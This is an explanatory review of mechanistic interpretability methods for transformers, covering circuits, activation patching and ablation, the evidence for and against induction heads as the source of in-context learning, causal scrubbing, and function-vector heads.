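# Open problems in mechanistic interpretability of transformers and the hazards of circuit search

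## What a circuit claim says and how it can be tested

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers look for the internal parts that produce a given behaviour and try to say what each part does. Programmers write the procedure that trains a network, but nobody writes the method the trained network uses to solve a problem. Researchers have to recover that method from the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and from the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes between input and output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can observe all of these numbers exactly, change any of them at will and repeat every experiment perfectly, but still do not understand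 the system as a whole.

Many proposed explanations take the form of a circuit, a small part of the network that the researcher claims produces one behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out the idea for InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended it to transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers disagree about what it takes to establish a circuit, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the field's standards as evolving.

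### The transformer as a graph

A transformer language model receives text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each token first becomes a vector, a list of numbers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model on which researchers have done much of their circuit work, uses 768 numbers per token. From then on the model keeps one running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Every component reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. At any depth, then, the residual stream is a plain sum:

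$$\text{residual stream} = \text{token vector} + \text{outputs of earlier attention heads} + \text{outputs of earlier MLP layers}$$

(The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Elhage and colleagues mostly fold into the neighbouring weights.)

An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It does two separable things. The QK matrix, a product of the head's "query" and "key" weights, sets where the head attends: it yields a score for each pair of positions, and the scores become weights $A_{ij}$ that say how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. The OV matrix, a product of the "output" and "value" weights, sets what the head copies. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the head adds to position $i$ the vector

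$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

In the prompt "The capital of France is", a head at the last word might use its QK matrix to attend to "France" and its OV matrix to copy information about France. Describing what the head does therefore involves two claims, one about where it attends and one about what it copies. The attention pattern is evidence only for the first, since a head can attend to "France" without copying anything useful from it.

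A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. It uses a matrix to expand the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and uses a second matrix to return the result to the original size. These layers were hard to analyze from the start. Elhage and colleagues had so little success with them that they mostly studied toy transformers without any.

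After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token. Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, up to normalisation, and each component's direct contribution is one of its terms.

We can therefore draw the network as a graph. The nodes are the components, and an edge runs from one component to a later one that can read its output. Because components read from and write to the shared residual stream, almost every component has an edge to every later one. Even GPT-2 small, with 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, gives a dense graph.

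### Circuits, features and superposition

A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, made up of some of the nodes and edges, that is supposed to account for one behaviour. In practice the behaviour is defined by a set of prompts, and the claim covers only prompts of that kind. The claim usually comes with an explanation, such as "this head finds the country and that layer looks up its capital". Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways in which the explanation may match the model. Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation and the model give the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness means that the intermediate steps of the explanation also match the model's intermediate activations. Two different algorithms can agree on every output, so a circuit may meet the first standard but not the second.

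The nodes need not be whole heads and layers. Researchers would prefer nodes that each represent one thing, but single neurons often represent several. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no visual property in common. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and attention heads can be too. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the weight between them represents 25 possible relations, and nobody can read it as any one of them.

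Researchers therefore use the notion of a feature, which is a direction in the network's activations, or a unit learned from them, that stands for one recognisable property. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, that changing the feature should change the behaviour tied to that property. The usual explanation of polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Olah and colleagues found an apparent example, in which one layer had a clean car detector and the next spread the car feature over neurons that mainly detected dogs. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to one another but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles, and if cars and dogs seldom appear together, the overlap causes little interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the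 effect in small networks built for the purpose. In one example, a model trained to store five features in two dimensions began to overlap them once they were sparse (rarely active).

A label on a head or neuron in a circuit describes what that component did on the prompts someone looked at. The component may do something else on other prompts.

### Activation patching

To find out whether a component matters for a behaviour, a researcher has to change the component and see what happens to the output. The common way to do this is activation patching, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) is a practical guide to it. Activation patching requires two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and three runs of the model.

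1. In the clean run the model processes the France prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run the model processes the Italy prompt.
3. In the patched run the model processes the Italy prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, for example the output of a head A at the last position, with the value saved from the clean run. Everything downstream then computes with the foreign value.

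The measure is usually the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The logits below are invented. The last row, which patches in the opposite direction, is discussed later.

| Run | Prompt | Replaced value | "Paris" | "Rome" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | France | none | 18 | 13 | +5 |
| Corrupted | Italy | none | 13 | 18 | −5 |
| Patched | Italy | head A, from the France run | 16 | 15 | +1 |
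| Patched in reverse | France | head A, from the Italy run | 17 | 13 | +4 |

The patch moved the logit difference from −5 to +1, out of a possible distance of 10:

$$\frac{1-(-5)}{5-(-5)} = 0.6$$

Head A's output alone restored 60 per cent of the difference between the two prompts, but there are several ways to misread that figure.

Patching detects only what differs between the prompts. Both prompts here are English sentences about capitals, so the components that make the model name a capital rather than a river or a king will show no effect, however important they are. Finding those components would take another pair, such as "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is".

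A patch can score 50 per cent on this metric merely by damaging the model. If the model could no longer tell Paris from Rome, the logit difference would go to zero, which the formula would report as a recovery of 50 per cent. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the separate logits. In the example, the "Paris" logit rose by three, which is evidence against mere damage. The 60 per cent recovery would mean much less if only the "Rome" logit had changed.

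Patching results also depend on a component's position in the network. A late component's clean activation already depends on the clean outputs of earlier layers, so patching it in can restore the answer even if the key computation happened ten layers earlier. Path patching, which restricts the replacement to chosen connections, helps distinguish components that perform that computation from those that pass on its result.

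### Necessity, sufficiency and kinds of ablation

The last row of the table shows that putting head A's Italy value into the France run lowers the logit difference only from 5 to 4. Head A is therefore hardly necessary for the answer Paris, even though it is enough to move the answer most of the way there.

Copying clean values into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into a clean run ("noising") tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. Suppose component C produces the answer if either A *or* B delivers the right information. Corrupting A alone then does nothing, because B still delivers it, but restoring A alone brings the answer back. If C needs both A *and* B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one does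 not bring it back. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss parts of one kind of circuit or the other. Real transformers contain "or" structures, including backup heads that take over when another head fails.

Noising belongs to a wider family of interventions called ablations, which remove a component's information. They differ in what goes in its place:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, though. If a head always adds roughly the same vector and later layers have come to depend on it, zeroing the head does damage even where the head carries no information about the prompt.
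- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a set of prompts. That keeps the constant part and removes what varies.
- Resampling ablation puts in the output that the component had on another prompt, as in the last row of the table. The value is at least one that the model really produces, and the choice of the other prompt determines which information disappears.

Researchers can also use ablation to test a whole circuit. They ablate everything outside it and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the output of this ablated model matches that of the full model. The circuit should also be complete, with no missing parts, and minimal, with no unnecessary ones. All these scores depend on the ablation used, so a faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless it is reported with the kind of ablation and the set of prompts.

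### How a story comes to look like a finding

Patching shows that a component has an effect, but the researcher still has to explain what the component does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), compares two approaches. In reverse-engineering, researchers start with parts of the network and try to work out what role each one plays. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a role and look for the parts that fill it. The review divides reverse-engineering into three steps. Decomposition cuts the network into parts, such as heads, neurons or features. Description proposes what each part does and how the parts interact. Validation checks whether the proposal is right. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers often skip validation and treat hypotheses as conclusions.

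There are about 770 trillion ways to choose ten of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, even before choosing edges or MLP layers. A search procedure that ranks components by their effect and keeps the best ones selects from this space without inspecting all of it, and so does a person who scrolls through attention patterns until one looks familiar. Among so many subgraphs, some will fit a readable story by accident. A check therefore counts as evidence only to the extent that a true story is more likely to pass it than a false one, and a check that most readable stories would pass provides little evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues in statistical terms that when the data do not single out one explanation, the chance of recovering a spurious one grows with the size and complexity of the set of explanations under consideration.

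A subgraph that does a task well may not reveal how the full network does it. Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2020 that one can "train" a network just by deleting the weights that do not help and leaving the rest unchanged. The subgraph's performance may likewise come from the selection of its parts.

The early vision circuits were open to the same objection. *Zoom In* presents a handful of appealing examples from a network with a great many neurons and weights: curve detectors, a pathway for dog heads that face left or right, and a car detector built from wheel and window detectors. It does not correct for how many other combinations could have been picked. Finding neurons whose connections look sensible and then explaining them is a good way to form a hypothesis, but a weak way to confirm it.

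The objection is weaker for some examples than for others. Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments for the curve detectors, including synthetic images with controlled curvature and a reimplementation in which they set all the weights by hand. The reimplementation largely reproduced the original neurons' responses, which a false account would have been unlikely to do. They also call circuits falsifiable because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. That is the right test, but they published the dog-head circuit without it and left it to a future article.

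Leavitt and Morcos (2020) made the general case in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. Their main example was the saliency map, a heatmap over an image that is supposed to show what a classifier relied on. Many saliency methods produced nearly the same map after experimenters replaced all the network's parameters with random ones, and the maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People had judged the maps by how plausible they looked, but a map that follows the outline of a cat looks plausible whatever the network is doing.

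They also show how to strengthen a hypothesis by degrees, using neurons that respond selectively to one property:

- "Selective neurons are the foundation of network function" cannot fail, because nobody can say what its falsehood would look like.
- "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" can fail, but the mere existence of something rarely tells us whether the network uses it.
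- "Ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy" is about causes.
- The strong version predicts that ablating curve-selective neurons lowers accuracy on images with round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. It also names a rival, that the network relies on directions spread over many neurons, and says which result would favour the rival.

By this measure, the claim "we found a circuit for capitals" is on the second rung, and an ablation that hurts performance moves it to the third. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says that today's causal methods meet the standard better than heatmaps did but still fall short. Intervening on a proposed feature often changes several behaviours at once. The same intervention may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several distinct features can each appear to control the same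 behaviour.

### Exploration, and predictions that can fail

Defenders of exploratory work rightly reply that one cannot test a hypothesis nobody has thought of. Olah and colleagues compare their essay with Robert Hooke's *Micrographia*, whose drawings included the first picture of a cell, a result that was important even though it was qualitative. They also found units in InceptionV1 that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, apparently to help detect the edges of objects against a blurred background. They had not thought of such a detector in advance, and would have missed it if they had only tested prior guesses. Leavitt and Morcos likewise call intuition an indispensable first step.

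So the disagreement is more about the status of exploratory results than about whether to explore. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory from confirmatory patching. Exploratory patching tests components one at a time, on narrow variations of a prompt, to generate hypotheses. Confirmatory patching replaces many components at once, on prompts that vary everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle. A circuit found through exploratory patching has not yet been confirmed, and reusing the discovery prompts makes the confirmatory test easier to pass.

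A prediction is a real test of a circuit claim when the researcher states it beforehand, it concerns inputs or interventions that were not used to find the circuit, and the result can be compared with a rival explanation or a null model (a comparison case with no relevant mechanism).

Suppose the claim is that head A carries the identity of the country to the last position. If the researcher predicts beforehand that the patch will recover at least half of the logit difference on twenty new pairs of countries, they can't later decide to count 20 per cent as a success. That prediction alone would not exclude the rival claim that the head carries the name of the capital, because both claims imply the same results on every prompt about capitals. To distinguish them, the researcher can take the head's output from "The capital of Japan is" and patch it into "The main language of France is". If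 the head carries the country, "Japanese" should gain on "French", but if it carries the capital, "Tokyo" should gain instead. If neither gains, the original claim must be limited to prompts about capitals or rejected.

For the null model, the researcher repeats the patch with randomly chosen heads from the same layer, or runs the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the network. If a random head recovers 55 per cent where head A recovered 60, there is little about head A in particular to explain.

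## Induction heads and in-context learning

A head's attention pattern is easy to plot and read, but in 2019 researchers disagreed over how much it explains. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights in language-processing models often disagreed with another measure of each input word's importance, based on the gradient of the output with respect to that word. They could also find very different attention weights that led to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on how one defines explanation, and that a fair test has to take the whole model into account. When they found alternative weights, those weights did badly on a simple diagnostic test. Even on this view, which is more favorable to attention, an attention pattern needs further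 testing before it counts as an explanation. The best-known claim about attention heads in transformers began with a striking pattern, and researchers have since tested it in several ways.

### How two heads copy a sequence

Elhage and colleagues found the pattern in small transformers without MLP layers and named the heads responsible induction heads. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model receives as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Mrs Durs". Even a model that never met the name in training can predict "ley", because "ley" followed "urs" last time. In general, the text has the form A B … A, and the model predicts B. The simplest way to do this takes two heads in different layers:

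1. At the first "ley", a head in the earlier layer attends one position back and adds a vector to the residual stream that records "the token before this one was *urs*". This is a previous-token head.
2. At the second "urs", a head in the later layer compares the current token with those records. The record at the first "ley" matches, so the head attends there. This is the induction head.
3. The OV matrix of the induction head copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of "ley".

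The match in the second step comes out of the QK matrix. Let $e(t)$ be the vector for token $t$ and $p(t)$ the vector by which the previous-token head records that $t$ came before. If we ignore position and the other heads, the residual stream at the first "ley" is $e(\text{ley}) + p(\text{urs})$, and the attention score from the second "urs" is

$$e(\text{urs})^\top W_{QK}\, e(\text{ley}) \;+\; e(\text{urs})^\top W_{QK}\, p(\text{urs}).$$

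The first term compares the two tokens themselves and matters little here. The second is large whenever the recorded token matches the current one, whichever token that is. The rule therefore works on nonsense strings too, unlike a memorised table of which words tend to follow which. It also needs two layers, because in a one-layer model no earlier head has written anything at "ley", so the score there can depend only on "ley" and its position.

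Other circuits can produce the same behaviour. Anthropic researchers saw signs of one in GPT-2 that uses token positions. An earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and retrieves that occurrence's position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. We cannot tell which circuit a model uses just from seeing it complete A B … A with B.

### Defining an induction head by what it does

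*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's larger study, covered models whose circuits nobody could yet read from the weights. It therefore defined an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice in a row. The head must show prefix matching, which means that it attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, and copying, which means that its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

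Researchers usually measure prefix matching as an average attention weight. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) states one version clearly. If a sequence of $N$ tokens occupies positions 1 to $N$ and its repeat occupies positions $N+1$ to $2N$, the score of a head is

$$\text{score} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1},$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. The token at position $N+1$, for example, first occurred at position 1, so the head should attend to position 2, right after it. A head that always puts all its attention there scores 1.

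This formula contains only attention weights, so copying needs a separate score, and a head can score high on one and low on the other. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that scored 0.85 on prefix matching and only 0.20 on copying. On ordinary text, the same head helped with translation. When a sentence appeared in English and then in French, the head attended to the English word whose translation came next, even where the word order differed. They guessed that later layers process its output further. A head that copies literally on random tokens may therefore do something more interesting on real text, which researchers can't identify from the score alone.

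### The case for induction heads as the source of in-context learning

Language models predict better when they have more context. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most of this improvement, called in-context learning, in transformers of any size. The term has two meanings, and the later dispute depends on the difference between them. Many researchers mean few-shot learning, in which the model does a task after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues used the term more broadly to mean that the loss (the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) falls as the text goes on. They measured this as the difference between the loss at the 50th token and at the 500th.

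They trained or examined 34 transformers and offered six lines of evidence, the first of which was timing. In every model with more than one layer, the loss difference rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. (A nat is a unit of loss, and a gain of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about one and a half times the probability it otherwise would.) Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training curve showed a small bump. One-layer models, which can't build the two-head mechanism, had neither the heads nor the jump.

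Such a coincidence across dozens of models is unlikely to be chance, but it may reflect a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this may be when a model first learns to chain heads across layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. They also had only about 15 snapshots of training for each large model, so the coincidence is less surprising in those models.

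Their second line of evidence was an intervention on the architecture. They altered the attention heads so that the key at each position, the vector that other positions match against, could mix in the key from one position back:

$$k_j \;\to\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

Each head learns its own $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. With this change, a single head can do what otherwise takes two. If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models should now show the jump, and deeper models might show it earlier. Both happened. The prediction could have failed, but the altered key would also help any other mechanism that depends on the preceding token.

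The third line of evidence, ablation, was the strongest. Ablating the induction heads in small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the loss difference. In small models with MLP layers, the effect was clear but harder to interpret, because in-context learning could also come from attention and MLP layers working together. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models.

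The other three lines of evidence made the idea plausible for large models. Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model, such as the translation head, performed more abstract tasks. Another head, given lines of text such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. The mechanism that Elhage and colleagues had read from the weights of a small model ought to help prediction wherever it occurs. The training curves of large models also looked like those of small ones. The table gives Olsson and colleagues' own ratings of how well each line of evidence supports the claim that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning.

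| Line of evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads and the jump appear together | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Ablation | strong, causal | medium, causal | none |
| Examples of abstract copying | none | none | plausibility |
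| Mechanism read from the weights | weak, mechanistic | none | none |
| Continuity from small to large | none | none | analogy |

The evidence was strongest for models that are not used in practice. The paper acknowledges this and calls its case preliminary and indirect, but its title and central hypothesis became better known than the table. Later work still had to test whether the two-head account is accurate even in a small model, and whether induction heads do most of the in-context learning in a large one.

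### Causal scrubbing

Ablating a head shows that it matters but doesn't test an explanation of how it works. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, devised causal scrubbing to test such explanations (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, *Causal Scrubbing*, 2022). The researcher first writes the explanation as a graph, in which each node stands for something the network supposedly computes and corresponds to a component of the network. Anything in the network without a counterpart in the graph is irrelevant according to the explanation. If the explanation is right, the network should perform no worse when irrelevant activations are replaced with their values on random other inputs, and relevant ones with their values on any input that gives the corresponding node the same value.

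One of their examples is a network that receives three numbers. The explanation is that component A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, component B checks whether the second does, a later component D combines the two checks with "or", and component C does nothing relevant. Take the input (5, 6, 7). The value of A on (8, 0, 4) should serve equally well, because 8 also exceeds 3. For B, any input whose second number exceeds 3 will do, and for C any input at all. The algorithm makes all the replacements the explanation allows, at once:

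1. Draw a reference input from the dataset and start at the network's output.
2. For each relevant component that feeds into the current one, draw a new input on which the explanation assigns that component the same value as on the reference input. Work out its activation by repeating the procedure one step further back.
3. For the irrelevant components that feed in, draw one random input and use their activations on it.
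4. Compute the current component from this mixture. When the procedure has returned to the output, record the loss.
5. Repeat for many reference inputs and average.

The result is the loss of the "scrubbed" model, which keeps only the relationships named in the explanation. To turn it into a score, one compares it with the loss of the intact model and with a baseline in which the explanation explains nothing:

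$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

A score of 100 per cent means that the scrubbed model does as well on average as the real one. The score can go above 100 per cent or below zero, so it isn't a true fraction. The baseline also varies with the experiment. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* uses the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers, while the induction experiment uses a different baseline.

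### The two-head story under test

In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the Redwood team applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They used attention patterns to identify two induction heads in the second layer and one previous-token head in the first. They scored the model on web text, only after tokens for which induction is often helpful. The intact model had a loss of 0.160. Feeding the two induction heads an unrelated text raised the loss to 0.213, leaving a gap of 0.053 to explain.

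In the standard account of induction heads, the query (what the head searches for) depends only on the current token, the key (what it matches against) only on the previous-token head, and the value (what it copies) only on the attended token. Scrubbing every other input gave a loss of about 0.194, which recovers 35 per cent of the gap between a model with useless induction heads and the real model.

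The team then relaxed the hypothesis step by step. The table shows the loss recovered when they scrubbed the three inputs separately and all together.

| Version of the explanation | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard two-head story | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Query and key may use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
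| Leaves four first-layer heads intact for query and key | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats three of these heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also separates typical from atypical positions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Most of the missing information was ordinary. Several first-layer heads attend to the current token and re-encode it, and the induction heads had learned to read that version as well as the original. The induction heads also matched longer stretches, such as "D" and "urs" together, whereas in the standard explanation they match only one token. The last row covers quirks of the previous-token head, which, for instance, tends to skip an apostrophe and attend to the word before it.

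The explanation in the fourth row scores 91 per cent, higher than the 89 per cent in the bottom row, but it explains less because it leaves whole heads intact without describing what they contribute. An explanation that treated everything in the network as relevant would score 100 per cent and be uninformative. The researchers also chose each refinement after seeing earlier results, so the 89 per cent measures how well they could fit an explanation to this model, not the accuracy of a prediction made in advance. The failure of the first version is stronger evidence because they proposed that version before the test.

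### False explanations that pass

Causal scrubbing can reject an explanation, but a good score doesn't prove that the explanation is correct. Chan and colleagues give several reasons. One is that if two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't show which of them a component detects. Another is that part of the network may suppress a rule of thumb where it would mislead. If the data contain only cases where the rule works, an explanation that omits this part will look better than it is.

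A hypothesis about a circuit can score highly and still be incomplete. An earlier draft of *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* examined a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. It tested the claim that two heads check for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while a third checks the nesting. This claim had a recovery score of 88 per cent. The two heads also responded to whether the sequence began with an opening parenthesis, and adding this to the hypothesis raised the score to 93 per cent. The researchers could not have identified what was missing from the 88 per cent score alone.

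*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* reports tests on artificial graphs whose correct explanation is known. In one test, the graph added four digits, and the researchers tried all 24 possible orders of addition. The scrubbed loss was zero for the true order and rose as the proposed order moved further from it, as it should. But other false explanations passed. The explanation that a graph computed whether $x_0 > x_1$ got a perfect score when the graph actually computed whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$. The two comparisons always agree for positive numbers, so causal scrubbing can't distinguish them when the explanation treats the whole computation as one step.

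Errors can also cancel. Suppose that a model has a loss of 1 on one prompt and 3 on another, and that under a false explanation the scrubbed model has a loss of 3 on the first and 1 on the second. The average is 2 both times, so the explanation recovers 100 per cent of the loss, though it is wrong about both prompts. This can happen when the real model makes mistakes, because the scrubbed model can then do better on some inputs.

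The obvious remedy is to compare the losses prompt by prompt. Some of the Redwood researchers did that for induction in a follow-up, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. They tested the same story on a two-layer attention-only model of the same design, with a score that uses the absolute difference in loss at every token:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } |L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{model}}|}{\text{average of } |L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}|}$$

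In this experiment, errors in opposite directions add up rather than cancel. The standard account explained 28.2 per cent. Allowing for first-layer heads that re-encode the current token raised this to 48.6 per cent, and adding matches on up to three tokens raised it to 55.2 per cent. The researchers then examined individual words on which the patched and real models differed. They found that one of the two induction heads also raised the probability of some words that had already appeared, whether or not the preceding word matched. Including this effect brought the score to 73.5 per cent. The gap between this score and the earlier 89 per cent reflects more than cancellation, because this experiment covered all tokens and the earlier one covered only those where induction tends to help.

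One argument for the more forgiving average is that part of what a network does on any one input may be noise, such as interference between overlapping features. The *Causal Scrubbing* appendix argues that an explanation of why a model performs well should not have to reproduce this noise, but a word-by-word score penalizes explanations that leave it out. However, the induction head's second job was not noise, and the researchers found it by examining where the word-by-word errors fell.

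Buck Shlegeris, who co-invented the method, later wrote in a comment on *Causal Scrubbing* that its core contribution had been negative results. He thought induction heads were not the simple circuit that many people had claimed, and said such results had led the team to give up interpretability research. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a really faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. Someone pointed out in reply that some explanations of toy models, including one of how a small network does modular arithmetic, had held up well under the same kind of test. Explanations can evidently score well under the method, but the two-head explanation of induction did not, even in the kind of model in which Elhage and colleagues had first described it.

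### Function vectors as a rival

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, offered a competing account to the wider claim about how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning. They found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task itself, which they called a function vector. In the few-shot prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", for example, the task is "give the opposite". The answer "small" doesn't appear in the prompt, so literal copying can't supply it. When they extracted the function vector and added it to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples, the model tended to carry out the task anyway.

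To find these heads, one first averages each head's output over many prompts for the same task. Call this average $\bar{a}^t$ for head $a$ and task $t$. Then one takes prompts in which the example answers have been shuffled, so that they no longer demonstrate anything, and patches the average in. The function-vector (FV) score is the gain for the right answer $y$:

$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p};\, a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y],$$

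where $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for $y$. This is activation patching, used to test whether a head's output is sufficient to bring back the right answer.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads in twelve models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2. In each model, they took the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by FV score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the rest. The scores were still related. FV heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high by FV score.

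Because of that correlation, removing "the induction heads" may also remove heads that carry function vectors (FV heads), and a researcher could then wrongly attribute the damage to the loss of induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran their ablations twice. In the first round, they ablated the highest-scoring heads of each kind, from 1 to 20 per cent of all heads, by replacing each head's output with its average. In the second, they left intact the top 2 per cent of the other kind. They measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks with ten examples per prompt, none of which were among the 26 tasks they had used to find the FV heads.

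In the first round, removing FV heads did more harm than removing induction heads, which did more harm than removing random heads. The harm from removing induction heads agrees with earlier studies that had credited them. In the second round, most of the effect of removing induction heads disappeared. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top FV heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads, but removing FV heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt it badly. The difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

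The control for overlap is partial. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, so the exclusion list covers about 20 of them. A head at the 95th percentile for induction ranks around 50th, so it is not excluded. Many of the "non-induction" FV heads may therefore still do a fair amount of induction. But the same weakness makes the negative result more convincing, because the induction heads that Yin and Steinhardt removed probably still had above-average FV scores, and removing them did no more harm than removing random heads.

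The selection methods also favour the FV heads. The FV score selects heads by their effect on few-shot prompts, while the induction score selects them by where they attend in a random sequence, so we should expect the FV heads to matter more for few-shot answers. Using separate tasks for selection and testing rules out heads that only help on particular tasks, but it doesn't make the two methods equivalent. A fairer comparison would also select the induction heads by their causal effect, for example on copying.

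### Two measures and two answers

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations on 10,000 texts using Olsson and colleagues' measure, the drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th. In models above 345 million parameters, the ranking reversed: removing induction heads reduced this measure more than removing FV heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head had no clearly greater effect than removing random heads. So much of the contradiction between the two papers comes from using "in-context learning" to mean two different things. Late in a long document, many words and names have occurred before, so copying them lowers the loss, whereas giving the opposite of "big" requires something other than copying.

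Olsson and colleagues described both meanings of in-context learning and chose the broader one because it did not depend on particular tasks. They expected the two to correlate on average, but the ablations suggest that they correlate less than expected.

In the Pythia models, which train for 143,000 steps, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function vector (FV) heads around step 16,000. Many of the later FV heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. They conjecture that induction helps models learn the more complex FV mechanism. Few-shot accuracy fits this in part, since it began to rise at about the time induction heads formed and kept rising long afterwards. Alternatively, these heads may do several things at once, and their induction scores may fall only because their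 attention is spread over more tasks. Yin and Steinhardt think this less likely, because removing FV heads without strong induction scores still seriously harms performance.

### Choosing the random heads

All of these conclusions rest on a comparison with random heads, which studies choose differently. Induction heads are mostly in the early and middle layers and FV heads are somewhat deeper, so a random sample from the whole model differs from both in depth as well as function. For this reason, Yin and Steinhardt also ablated random heads from specific layers. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) tests models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. For every induction-like head removed from a layer, its control removes one random head from the same layer.

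*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* draws its random control heads only from outside the top 300 by induction score. This keeps induction heads out of the control group, but it may also fill the group with heads that do little, and almost any active head would look important by comparison.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for GPT-2 small, in which the model must complete a repeated sequence of four common words. The procedure uses one part of the data to choose the five heads whose removal does the most harm. The controls are 1,000 random sets of five heads, enough for a researcher to count how often a random set does as much damage as the chosen heads. A second task, simple addition, tests whether removing the heads harms copying in particular or the model in general. This test works only if the intact model can do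 addition, since an ablation can't lower a score of zero.

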